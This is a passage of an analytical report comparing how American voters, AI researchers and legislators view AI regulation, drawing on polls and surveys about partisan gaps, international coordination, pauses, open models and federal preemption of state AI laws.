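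Republicans also prefer independence on issues unrelated to AI. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 27% of adults said the United States should act in international crises without the backing of its allies. Zeale (2026), a news site, gives the party figures as 48% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats. That 40-point gap is about twice as wide as the one in Fox's poll. It is also fairly new, since 77% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats opposed acting alone when asked the same question in 1998. In a 2025 Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, four in ten Republicans said the country should consult its allies before major foreign policy decisions, about the same share as chose coordination in Fox's poll.

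I would not read too much into that match, because the questions differ.

 The simplest reading is still that many voters answered Fox from their general view of foreign policy and not from any view of AI.

The arguments in the institute's question are a less likely cause. In it, opponents of agreements warned that they could give foreign governments influence over US companies while China developed AI without restrictions. This warning should appeal more to Republicans, who are more likely than Democrats to think it is important for the United States to lead in AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). But if hearing such warnings divided the parties, the gap should be wider in the institute's poll than in Fox's, where voters heard none, and it is narrower. The supporters' case, which mentioned bioweapons and allies, may have cancelled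 the effect among Republicans.

Earlier in the call, Fox's interviewers had asked about the war in Iran and President Trump's summit with China's president, Xi Jinping. Those questions could have led voters to think about party loyalty and foreign rivals, but more than 20 other questions came in between.

### Allies, Europe and China

The institute's report labels its item "Coordinate with allies on standards", but the question was about "other countries", and only the supporters' argument mentioned allies. The 49% and 55% therefore do not directly measure support for working with allies, which could be higher.

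Voters may think of different countries when they hear "other countries", and Democrats and Republicans differ in which ones they trust. In March 2025, Pew Research Center asked adults whether they trusted the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. More Democrats trusted the EU (54%) than trusted their own country, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China, including 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats. The parties differed by about 21 points in trust of the EU and 8 points in distrust of China. A question that names European regulators may therefore divide the parties more than one that names Chinese regulators, because most people in both parties distrust China.

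Pew did not ask about the UN in that survey. Maryland's result can't replace the missing data, because it measured support for a treaty rather than confidence in the agency behind it.

Voters who distrust China as a regulator may still support a deal with it. In a May 2026 ARI survey of 750 Republican voters, 77% said they would support Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China, and 47% of them chose "strongly support".

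 That 47% is a share of all the Republicans in the poll, and only 9% were opposed.

The wording encouraged support by presenting the deal more as an American victory than as a negotiation. Respondents were told that Trump would "force them to agree to American rules", that terrorists would lose the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that America would set the global standard. They were not told what the United States would give up in return, or how anyone would check that China complied. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Republicans reject international agreements as such. If the Republicans in ARI's poll resemble those in Fox's, at least 37% of Republicans would both want the United States to act independently on AI regulation and support this deal.

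Democrats, whom ARI did not interview, might dislike the man negotiating the deal even if they support its contents. A less favorable description of the deal could also reduce Republican support. The Star's *Rise in Republicans wary of China as bipartisan agreement lessens* (2026) describes Chicago Council research in which Republicans increasingly opposed friendly cooperation with China. The parties' feelings towards China were 16 points apart, the widest gap in half a century.

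The parties also differ over which country leads in AI. Pew found in June 2026 that 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans thought China was already ahead. People who hold that view might see an international agreement as a way to restrain China, while others might see it as giving up a US lead.

Only an experiment could separate these influences. A pollster could randomly vary the partner (allies, or a UN agency that includes China) and the alternative ("oppose", or "act independently"), making four versions of one question. Every respondent would count towards both comparisons, but the poll would still need several times the usual sample to detect a 10-point change in the party gap. Americans in the seven-country experiment, which randomly varied its proposals, showed no clear preference between national and international rules, but the results were not reported by party.

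### Whether partisans divide most here

Fox's result supports the claim that international coordination divides ordinary Democrats and Republicans more than any other AI measure. In the same poll, the parties were only 6 points apart on putting the public interest before innovation. Coordination is also the only measure covered so far on which most Democrats and most Republicans chose opposite sides.

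That claim is too strong given other results. The Program for Public Consultation cites an April 2025 Quinnipiac poll in which 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a wider gap than Fox found. The partisan gaps on questions about cooperation include some of the narrowest and some of the widest.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
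|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulation like the FDA's (AI Policy Institute, July 2023) | 71% | 41% | 30 points |
| Develop AI with a broad coalition (Vigers and Lall, for Gallup, 2025) | 58% | 30% | 28 points |
| Government not doing enough to regulate AI (Quinnipiac, April 2025) | 83% | 57% | 26 points |
| Against opening powerful models (AI Policy Institute, May 2024) | 48% | 74% | 26 points |
| Coordinate AI regulations (Fox News, May 2026) | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 points |
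| International agency for AI (Program for Public Consultation, 2024) | 84% | 71% | 13 points |
| Shared safety standards (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 55% | 49% | 6 points |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) | 77% | 75% | 2 points |

Party gaps are most fairly ranked within a single survey, where the sample and dates are the same for every item. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, at least eight other questions had a wider party gap than the one on shared standards. The shared standards item stood out for its low support. It had the lowest Republican support of the fifteen items in the institute's chart, 12 points below the next lowest, and the lowest Democratic support by one point.

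Education, gender and age divided respondents on that item more than party did. The institute's crosstabs show support of 64% among college graduates and 49% among everyone else, 62% among men and 48% among women, and 61% among people over 65 and 44% among those under 35. Independents, at 60%, were more supportive than Democrats or Republicans. The political gap looks wider by 2024 vote, with 60% of Harris voters and 49% of Trump voters in favour, but those 11 points are about half the gap that Fox found between the parties.

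## What AI researchers support

Surveys of AI researchers cover far fewer topics than polls of the public. They have asked about regulation in general, the pace of development, a pause and open models. A search found none that asked about licensing or required testing, and almost nothing on international bodies. None of their answers were collected after spring 2025, while many of the public polls are from 2026.

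### Five surveys

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared experts living in the United States with the public in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, for the Pew Research Center. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers in 92 countries in *What are AI researchers worried about?* Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed authors for AI Impacts, a project that collects researchers' forecasts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its own community. Bao (2022) surveyed authors at US institutions a few months before ChatGPT came out, in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*.

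| Survey | Date | People invited | Answers analysed | Question closest to the four measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | March–April 2022 | Corresponding authors of AI-related papers, US institutions | 2,199 | Are existing rules sufficient? |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Authors at major AI conferences and journals | 2,778 | Would faster or slower progress be better? |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints, worldwide | 4,260 | Should advanced models be open source? |
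| McClain and colleagues | August–October 2024 | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, living in the US | 1,013 | Will regulation go too far, or not far enough? |
| AAAI | 2024–25 | AAAI's community | 475 | Should research pause until safety mechanisms exist? |

Few of the people invited replied. Bao's response rate was 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4.3% of those emailed.

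### Regulation in general

Pew asked experts and the public the same questions in 2024. The table draws on the main report and its chapter on regulation, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025).

| Answer, 2024 | Experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| More worried that the government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | About 60% |
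| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

Experts were about four times as likely as the public to be mainly excited about AI, but the two groups answered the question on regulation almost identically. On that question, 21% of experts and 16% of the public were unsure. Among the rest, roughly 70% of each group worried more about too little regulation than too much.

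This is surprising at first, because members of the public who see less risk in AI tend to be less keen on regulating it. A possible explanation is that researchers in Bao's survey expected about as much harm from AI as the public did, but a good deal more benefit. Researchers rated the likelihood of various effects on a scale from 1 to 7, and their answers were compared with those from a 2020 survey of the US public. The average ratings for AI displacing workers were 5.0 among researchers and 5.1 among the public. For worsening inequality they were 4.5 and 4.3, and for strengthening the US economy they were 5.2 and 3.7.

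Someone who expects both has reason to want rules and to keep building. An expert at a non-profit told Pew's interviewers that too much regulation would leave the country behind, but that having no guardrails at all "is wild".

Pew asked whether respondents worried more that the government would regulate AI too little or too much, so the 56% doesn't measure support for any particular law. A person can worry about lax regulation and still dislike every proposed bill. Interviewing also ended just before the 2024 election, when "the government" meant the Biden administration, so the answers might be different now.

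O'Donovan and colleagues found that 47% of researchers in academic jobs said AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 43% of researchers in industry and 37% of the British public. A quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Without those responses, the share is about 49% for both academic researchers and the public.

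### The pace of development and a pause

Researchers disagree much more about how fast AI should progress. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* reports that in Grace and colleagues' survey, 27% thought the current pace was right, roughly 35% preferred slower progress, and a similar share preferred faster progress. "Much faster" was chosen by 15.6%, three times as many as chose "much slower".

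Americans answered a similar question very differently in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, where 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. The surveys were three years apart, and Grace and colleagues asked which pace would be better for humanity's future, not what governments or companies should do. But the difference is too large for wording alone to explain.

Of the five surveys, only the AAAI survey has a direct result on a pause. The AI news site The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place, so at most 30% supported it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of US adults later in 2025, 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe.

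Part of that difference may arise because a pause on research would stop the researchers' own work, while most of the public would lose only some future products. The questions may also explain part of it, since public support for stopping fell to 30% when Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown as an option.

In the same AAAI survey, 82% of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, should be under public control if a private company develops it. If the same people answered this question and the one about a pause, at least 52% rejected the pause and wanted public control. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another AAAI result, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly.

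Advocates on either side sometimes argue from researchers' fears instead of their policy views. In Grace and colleagues' survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for the "one thing" that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer.

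The two findings can both be true, because a researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. Neither figure measures support for a pause, though the first is often quoted as if it did. A third or more of the same sample wanted faster progress.

The latest survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2024), covers researchers' expectations about how soon AI will reach human-level abilities, how quickly it will progress, and how good or bad the results will be. Its questions don't measure how many researchers support particular policies.

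### Open models

Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that "advanced AI models should be open-source". In the AI Policy Institute's 2023 and 2024 polls, more Americans opposed open-sourcing powerful models than supported it, so researchers and the public seem to disagree.

Differences in question wording probably widened the gap. The institute's 2024 question included a warning about biological weapons. O'Donovan and colleagues gave no arguments and no definition of "open source", which they acknowledge people understood in various ways. Researchers also have a professional interest in open models, because they can examine the internals of an open model but can only send queries to a closed one. More than three-quarters of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, and a majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting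 research priorities. For some of them, open models may have been mainly a way to reduce the companies' influence.

The result is also weak evidence about American researchers, who made up only a quarter of those who gave a country. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest on major issues, but they don't report the same check for the United States. Researchers who agree that models "should" be open could also support a law that keeps a few of the most dangerous ones closed.

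### Testing, licensing and international bodies

No survey of researchers shows whether AI experts support or oppose licensing. The nearest result comes from O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, in which two-thirds of respondents would hold the makers of AI systems accountable for what those systems do once in use. This is at least as consistent with support for liability after the fact as with support for a check before release. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier account of the same survey, reports that the public and researchers differ over who should keep the use of AI safe.

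Open letters do not make up for the missing survey data. A letter signed by a thousand researchers shows that those thousand agree with it, but nobody knows how many others read it and declined to sign.

The only evidence on how AI researchers view international bodies is a measure of trust. Bao cites work from before 2021 by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in which machine-learning researchers trusted international institutions more than the public did and trusted the military less. People who trust international institutions might be readier to accept an inspection agency or a treaty, but they might equally prefer voluntary standards. The researchers were not asked to choose between these options.

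### Researchers' politics

Of the five surveys, only Bao's reports researchers' ideology and none reports their party, so there is no figure for a party gap among researchers on any of the four measures. Pew's figures on regulation (56% of experts, 55% of the Republican public and 64% of the Democratic public) don't divide experts by party, so they can't be used to infer one.

In 2022, Bao asked US-based AI researchers to rate themselves from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) on economic and social issues. On average, they leaned liberal on economic issues (2.6) and more so on social issues (2.2).

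Some of the 2,199 respondents were surely libertarians in the American sense, but they were not typical. A libertarian would score high on the economic scale and low on the social one. The average economic score was higher than the average social score, but it was still on the liberal side of the midpoint. The two ratings were also positively correlated (r = 0.51), so people who were liberal on one kind of issue tended to be liberal on the other.

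Bao then used a statistical method that groups people by their pattern of answers about the likely risks and benefits of AI. The three largest groups contained 85% of the sample. All the figures in the table below except the shares are averages on five-point scales. In the last two columns, 1 means strong disagreement and 5 means strong agreement.

| What the group expects from AI | Share | Economic ideology | Social ideology | Existing rules for AI applications are sufficient | Advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from unknown risks |
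|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risks, lower benefits | 21% | 2.26 | 1.78 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| High risks, high benefits | 41% | 2.65 | 2.18 | 2.19 | 2.29 |
| Lower risks, high benefits | 23% | 2.84 | 2.43 | 2.60 | 2.70 |

The most liberal group was the least satisfied with existing rules, which matches the direction of the party gap in most public polls. But the least liberal group also leaned towards calling the rules for applications insufficient and putting protection before speed, so these groups differed in how strongly they held the same view.

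More conservative researchers saw slightly lower risks and slightly higher benefits from AI, after controlling for age, gender and other factors. But ideology and attitudes to the authority of science together accounted for only about 5% of the variation in perceived risk and 9% in perceived benefit.

Respondents to Bao's questionnaire also said whether the federal government should regulate each of ten applications, from chatbots to lethal autonomous weapons, so the same data could be used to test directly whether conservative researchers are less supportive of regulation. But the data were collected before ChatGPT, when few researchers had reason to think about licences or pauses.

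Other evidence on researchers' politics is indirect and easy to overread. Donation records cover only people who give money to campaigns. They leave out researchers on visas, because US law bars foreign nationals from giving unless they are permanent residents. Company totals also combine donations from scientists with those from lawyers and sales staff. Surveys of technology founders cover people who own businesses and would have to pay to comply with any new rule, so a founder's dislike of regulation is weak evidence of what the employees who train models think, and even weaker evidence of what professors think.

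### Who counts as a researcher, and who answers

The five surveys differed in whom they counted as AI researchers. The conferences Pew sampled from covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research. O'Donovan and colleagues included social scientists who study AI. Fewer than half of Bao's respondents worked in computer and information science, and 19% worked in medical sciences. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects in the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that Grace and colleagues left out the main AI ethics conferences.

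Mitchell received an invitation and ignored it. She suspects that the people who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard. That is a guess, but so few people replied that a modest difference in willingness to answer can change the result substantially.

In Pew's survey, 56% of respondents worried about lax regulation. If experts with that worry were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share among those invited would be about 39%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 72%. Pew does not weight the answers because no reliable figures exist for the whole field, and it describes the results as representing only the experts who responded.

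Bao checked for nonresponse bias by comparing people who answered the first email with those who needed reminders. The two groups were similar in age, gender and job title, and the sample's gender and racial make-up was close to that of US computer scientists. These checks are sensible, but they can't show whether the 92% who never answered held different opinions.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace and colleagues' survey for treating researchers as people with special access to the future, which they think hides uncertainty. The journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), defends asking researchers on the more modest ground that their familiarity with the technology lets them make educated guesses. The case for deferring to researchers on policy is weaker than either side's case about forecasts, because knowing how a model works helps in judging whether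 a test would catch a fault, but not in deciding how much delay is worth accepting.

Experts' views differ most by employer when the question is about companies. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. The two groups held similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI. Whether a survey finds that most experts lack confidence in companies therefore depends on its mix of respondents. The share would be 55% in a sample with three university experts for every one from business, and 44% if that ratio were reversed.

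Neither Pew nor O'Donovan and colleagues separate the staff of leading AI laboratories from everyone else in industry, so an engineer who trains frontier models and an analyst who predicts sales for a supermarket can both count as industry researchers. A pause or a licensing rule would affect laboratory staff first, but their views on either are largely unmeasured.

### AI workers inside a public survey

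The few respondents in a large public poll who work in AI may not show clearly what AI researchers support. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 52% of this group backed unrestricted development, but heavy regulation was the option they supported most, so both supporters and opponents of regulation could cite them.

One problem is the size of the subgroup. If 5% of the sample worked in AI, that would be 100 people, and the margin of error on the 52% would be about 10 points before any weighting.

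A worse problem is that some respondents may be wrongly counted as AI workers. Suppose that 1% of the 2,000 respondents worked in AI, and that 2% of the others ticked the box by mistake or without reading. The group would then contain 20 AI workers and about 40 people who didn't work in AI. Respondents who tick boxes carelessly also tend to approve of whatever they are asked about next, which would produce majorities for opposite policies. The survey can't show how many of its AI workers were misclassified, but checking job titles or recruiting AI workers through their publications would have kept most of the others out.

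## What legislators and officials support

Officials have answered even fewer surveys about AI than researchers have, but their bills, votes and statements are public. Commentators use this record to argue that political elites are sharply polarised on AI while voters are not. Here "elites" means elected officials, party leaders and others with direct influence on policy, whereas the seven-country experiment uses the word for high-status members of the public.

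Comparing voters' poll answers with legislators' votes is often unfair, because a voter only says whether a measure sounds good, while a senator votes on a long bill that combines many measures and may anger the president. Surveying officials with poll-style questions removes part of that difference.

### State legislators in 2021 and 2022

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and only about 43 respondents were Democrats. No respondents came from California or Texas.

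Overall, 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Almost all (96%) supported managing AI carefully, though a legislator can support that without committing to much.

| State legislators, 2021–22 | Democrats | Republicans | Higher party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | Democrats by 6 |
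| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% | Democrats by 9 |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer approaches | 67% | 38% | Democrats by 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: recommendations, as on social media | 53% | 48% | Democrats by 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% | Republicans by 3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% | Democrats by 33 |
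| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | Democrats by 36 |

With so few respondents, a party gap in this survey has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gaps on formal regulation, policing and weapons are well above that. The 6-point gap on social risks is consistent both with no difference and with Democrats being more than 20 points more concerned. The survey gives good evidence that most Republican legislators who replied took the risks seriously, but much weaker evidence that the parties agreed.

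Among Republicans, 53% preferred less formal oversight and 8% preferred to let the industry regulate itself. Their support for building the government's capacity and expertise in AI was also about 31 points lower than Democrats'. An agency needs that expertise to do licensing or pre-release review well.

The AI Policy Institute asked voters a fairly similar question, a choice between required and voluntary review. The party gap was 8 points among those voters and 29 among legislators. Legislators seem to have been more divided than voters, but the 21-point difference barely exceeds its margin of error of about 20 points, and the surveys were more than four years apart.

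### What sets off a party division

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new subject into a party dispute: how a bill's sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who lobbies and testifies, and which existing policy field the bill falls into. Legislators of both parties could agree about secrecy in AI systems, but they divided when the debate turned to racial bias. Republicans were more willing to accept a duty to notify people than a new burden on business. Sponsors can try to steer a bill away from a field where the parties already have fixed positions, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping".

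In 2019 Illinois passed a law requiring companies to tell job applicants if AI would review the video interviews they recorded, and to get their consent. The bill left committee with no debate or witnesses and passed with support from both parties. One Republican backed it in the floor debate as a good way to protect people.

Two years later, legislators considered an amendment for companies that relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview in person. It would require them to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to a state department. Another Republican, Representative Wheeler, defended it as just "dipping our toe in the water", with no fee, application or certification. Others thought it an unacceptable burden on small businesses, and a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

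The amendment changed both the problem and the tool, so it is unclear which change lost Republican votes. The division was also not large. But it suggests that the parties had supported the earlier version for different reasons. Republicans may have accepted notification because it was a light requirement and gave companies implicit approval to use AI, while Democrats may have wanted it as a first step. Jacobson and colleagues call this "pseudo-consensus". The same could be true of voters who tell a pollster that they support "regulation".

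Strict AI rules don't always divide legislators by party. In 2022, some Republicans in Colorado voted for a law that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. The state's 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill at its hearings, while none testified on the insurance bill, which set business associations against civil rights and consumer groups.

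All four laws in the study passed, so it has no example of a bill that failed because of party conflict. Later events fit its account of bias as a trigger. According to Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, legislators introduced dozens of comprehensive bills on algorithmic discrimination in 2025, and every one failed. States still enacted 159 AI laws that year, but shifted their focus from discrimination and reviews before deployment towards transparency, consumer protection and rules for companion chatbots. The report attributes the retreat on discrimination partly to the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programmes.

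State legislators were moving away from reviews before deployment, which resemble the testing that voters support in polls. In the same year, 79% of adults in the Maryland survey favoured a required test.

### Local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz et al., 2025) surveyed local policymakers in 2022 and 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

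Within a year, support among Republicans had grown from a minority to a clear majority, and the party gap had fallen from 32 points to 16. The overall rise in support was statistically significant, but the difference between the two parties' changes was not, so the narrowing of the gap could be due to chance. Republicans remained less supportive than Democrats of policies on specific problems, including unemployment, safety and fairness.

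A Democrat was president in both years, so a Republican takeover of the federal government cannot explain why these Republicans changed their views. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a more likely cause. Local officials are also further from party leaders in Washington than members of Congress are, and few of them would have to vote on a rule for the largest AI models.

A limited search found no later survey of legislators and no survey of congressional staff. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from what officials have proposed, voted for and said publicly.

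### Members of Congress and their voters

In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force on AI with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and its report contained 85 recommendations. Two years later, the parties' public positions were much further apart.

In June 2026, NOTUS published *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. The journalist Anusha Mathur collected members' statements and bills for the article and classified 256 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed.

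| June 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress generally critical of AI | Nearly 60% | Under 15% |
| Voters more concerned than excited | 61% | 52% |
| Members of Congress generally positive about AI | Under 15% | Nearly 70% |
| Voters more excited than concerned | 14% | 23% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans in positive views of AI is about 55 points in Congress and 9 points among voters. Almost all of this difference arises because Republicans in Congress hold very different views from Republican voters. Democrats in Congress hold views very similar to those of Democratic voters.

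The comparison is rough because it sets a journalist's labels for legislators' speeches against voters' answers about excitement. Mathur calls the method "inherently subjective", and it covers fewer than half of all members because the rest had put too little on record. The categories also mix opinions about AI with opinions about regulation. Sponsoring a bill to preserve state regulation tended to count as critical, while calling for faster permits for AI infrastructure tended to count as positive. A member who wanted both data centers and mandatory testing could be placed in any of the three groups.

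Members' objections also changed the figures. About a dozen Democrats were first classified as critical of AI, but switched to mixed after their offices learned of the label. Without these changes, the critical share among Democrats would have been around 9 points higher. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive. Some Democrats evidently worried about being called critics of AI, while Republicans were comfortable being called supporters.

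Even so, classification errors would have to be enormous to produce a 55-point gap if the parties agreed. The database can't show how many Republicans oppose a particular rule. None of the Republicans Mathur interviewed opposed all regulation, and Trump had just signed an order adding some oversight of AI companies.

Votes can make legislators look more united than they are. The House passed the Take It Down Act, which blocks the publication of intimate images without consent, including those made with AI, by 409 to 2. But leaders decide which bills reach the floor and have little reason to schedule one that would split their own party, so lopsided votes can coexist with deep disagreement over measures that never came to a vote. By late September 2026, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds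 us all’* (2026).

Studies of parliamentary speeches so far provide little evidence about support for regulation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers about 1.5 million speeches in 33 parliaments, but only 0.35% of the speeches concerned AI and work. It examines whether speakers treated AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers. This is weak evidence of their views on regulation, because a speaker who sees a threat may want retraining for workers rather than licensing rules for AI.

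### Bills in the states

Democrats introduce most of the state bills on AI. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* counts 260 measures introduced in 2025, 173 by Democrats, 84 by Republicans and three with bipartisan sponsorship. If Democrats still held about 45% of legislative seats, as they did when Jacobson and colleagues ran their survey, the average Democrat introduced about two and a half times as many AI bills as the average Republican.

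These counts measure who sponsors AI bills more than who supports AI governance. A legislator can vote for a bill without having sponsored it, and some AI bills promote the technology rather than regulate it. A second analysis, Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, links more AI lawmaking to Democratic leadership, younger electorates and the money to run new programmes. Because these features tend to occur in the same states, it's hard to separate the effect of party from that of wealth.

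In February 2026, Michigan Public's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* described the parties as cooperating on AI in state legislatures. Brennen and colleagues describe deepening partisanship over technology in the same legislatures. Both can be right, because legislators in red and blue states want to act but have different priorities. Child safety online and data centers are higher priorities in Republican states, and privacy and antitrust are higher in Democratic ones.

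Fortune (2026) reports that by June, despite Trump's warning, states were writing rules on how chatbots interact with children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to help prevent a catastrophe.

### Preemption, year by year

Preemption allows a closer comparison, because pollsters asked voters about the same kind of proposal Congress was considering. In May 2025 the polling firm Echelon Insights and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed preemption, surveyed 1,022 voters about a provision in the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. *New poll finds widespread bipartisan support among Americans for commonsense AI laws* (2025) reports that 59% of voters opposed including the provision, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%.

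| Date | Voters | Congress and the White House |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Republicans oppose the ten-year block by 50% to 31% | The House passes a budget bill containing the block |
| Summer 2025 | Voters oppose it by about 3 to 1 | The Senate removes it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Voters again oppose preemption by about 3 to 1 | Republican leaders drop it from the defence bill; Trump orders advisers to propose a national framework |
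| March 2026 | – | The White House publishes a framework that would override state rules |
| June 2026 | 16% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would bar states from regulating | A Republican and a Democrat propose a three-year block together with federal rules |

A 19-point lead among Republicans is too large to be chance, but its size depended on the wording. In the same poll, 68% of Republicans agreed that Congress should not prohibit state rules because that could roll back protections for children, and 78% agreed that states shouldn't have to "sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The 50% figure is the most cautious estimate of the three, although it may include people whose only objection was that the provision didn't belong in a budget bill.

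The House vote is a poor measure of what Republican members thought about preemption, because they were voting on the whole budget and the AI provision was a small part of it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the provision overstates Republican opposition. By then so many people had condemned the provision that, as NOTUS puts it, Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice, so the vote doesn't distinguish senators who opposed preemption from those who were avoiding the losing side.

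Toscano and Stone count two failed attempts by Republican leaders to put the idea into must-pass bills. Trump's order in December 2025 then called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a critical account from the same institute, Hayden (2026) traces the March framework to that order. The administration argued that a patchwork of state laws threatened innovation and national security, and it singled out "woke" laws in Democratic states such as Colorado and New York.

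The proposals had changed by 2026, which affects the comparison with voters. The 2025 provision would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 would block state rules on AI model development for three years but also create a federal rulebook, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

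Voters' views fit such a trade. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 54% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should regulate until Congress passes a federal law, the most popular answer in each party. Another 19% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans would let states set their own rules indefinitely.

The institute adds those two groups together and concludes that 70% of voters want states to keep some authority. But it is equally reasonable to add the largest group to the people who would bar states now, which shows that 67% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats accept or prefer that states eventually give way to Congress. So the survey is strong evidence against blocking states with nothing in return, but fairly weak evidence against the June draft. It doesn't show how strict a federal law would have to be for these voters to consider it a fair exchange.

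### Republicans against Republicans

Preemption of state AI laws divides Republicans from one another at least as clearly as it divides them from Democrats. When Republican leaders dropped it from the defence bill, John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, called it "controversial". *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* also quotes him saying that "both sides are kind of dug in", and describes a $150 million lobbying fight over the states' right to regulate AI.

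The two Republican positions differ in substance as well as tactics. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted to cut red tape so that American companies could win. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri argues that AI works against "the working man" and enriches a powerful elite. Toscano and Stone showed voters a quotation from each without naming the speaker. Among all voters surveyed, 44% agreed with Hawley's and 35% with Sacks's. Because voters had no names to signal party, the result shows how they judge the arguments rather than the speakers. Republicans alone might have ranked the arguments differently.

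Republican voters' views on preemption differ by where they live. In Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment, Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about preemption, but much clearer preferences appeared when the researchers grouped the states by Trump's share of the 2024 vote. Republican-aligned voters turned against Republican candidates who supported preemption in the 17 states where Trump did best, but favoured such candidates in the 16 states where he did worst, along with Washington, DC.

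The likely reason is that preemption would stop Republican voters' own legislature from regulating AI in a Republican state, but in a Democratic state it would stop a legislature they didn't choose. If so, part of the argument is about who should regulate AI, and both sides may agree that someone should. The voting effects are probably exaggerated because, as Toscano and Stone concede, people are bad at predicting whether one issue would change their vote.

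State legislators share an interest in keeping their powers. In 2025, lawmakers of both parties from all 50 states asked Congress not to stop them from acting on AI. Brennen and colleagues expected some Republican states to slow down out of deference to the administration and others to object strongly.

Democrats were not united either, and party alone does not explain any of the following objections to the Obernolte–Trahan draft. A leading House Democrat undercut it, and industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

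### How sharp the division is on each measure

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and their plans for AI bills make it clearer which measures party leaders now want. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) contrasts these plans with the record of the Republican-led Congress, which declined to pass restrictions.

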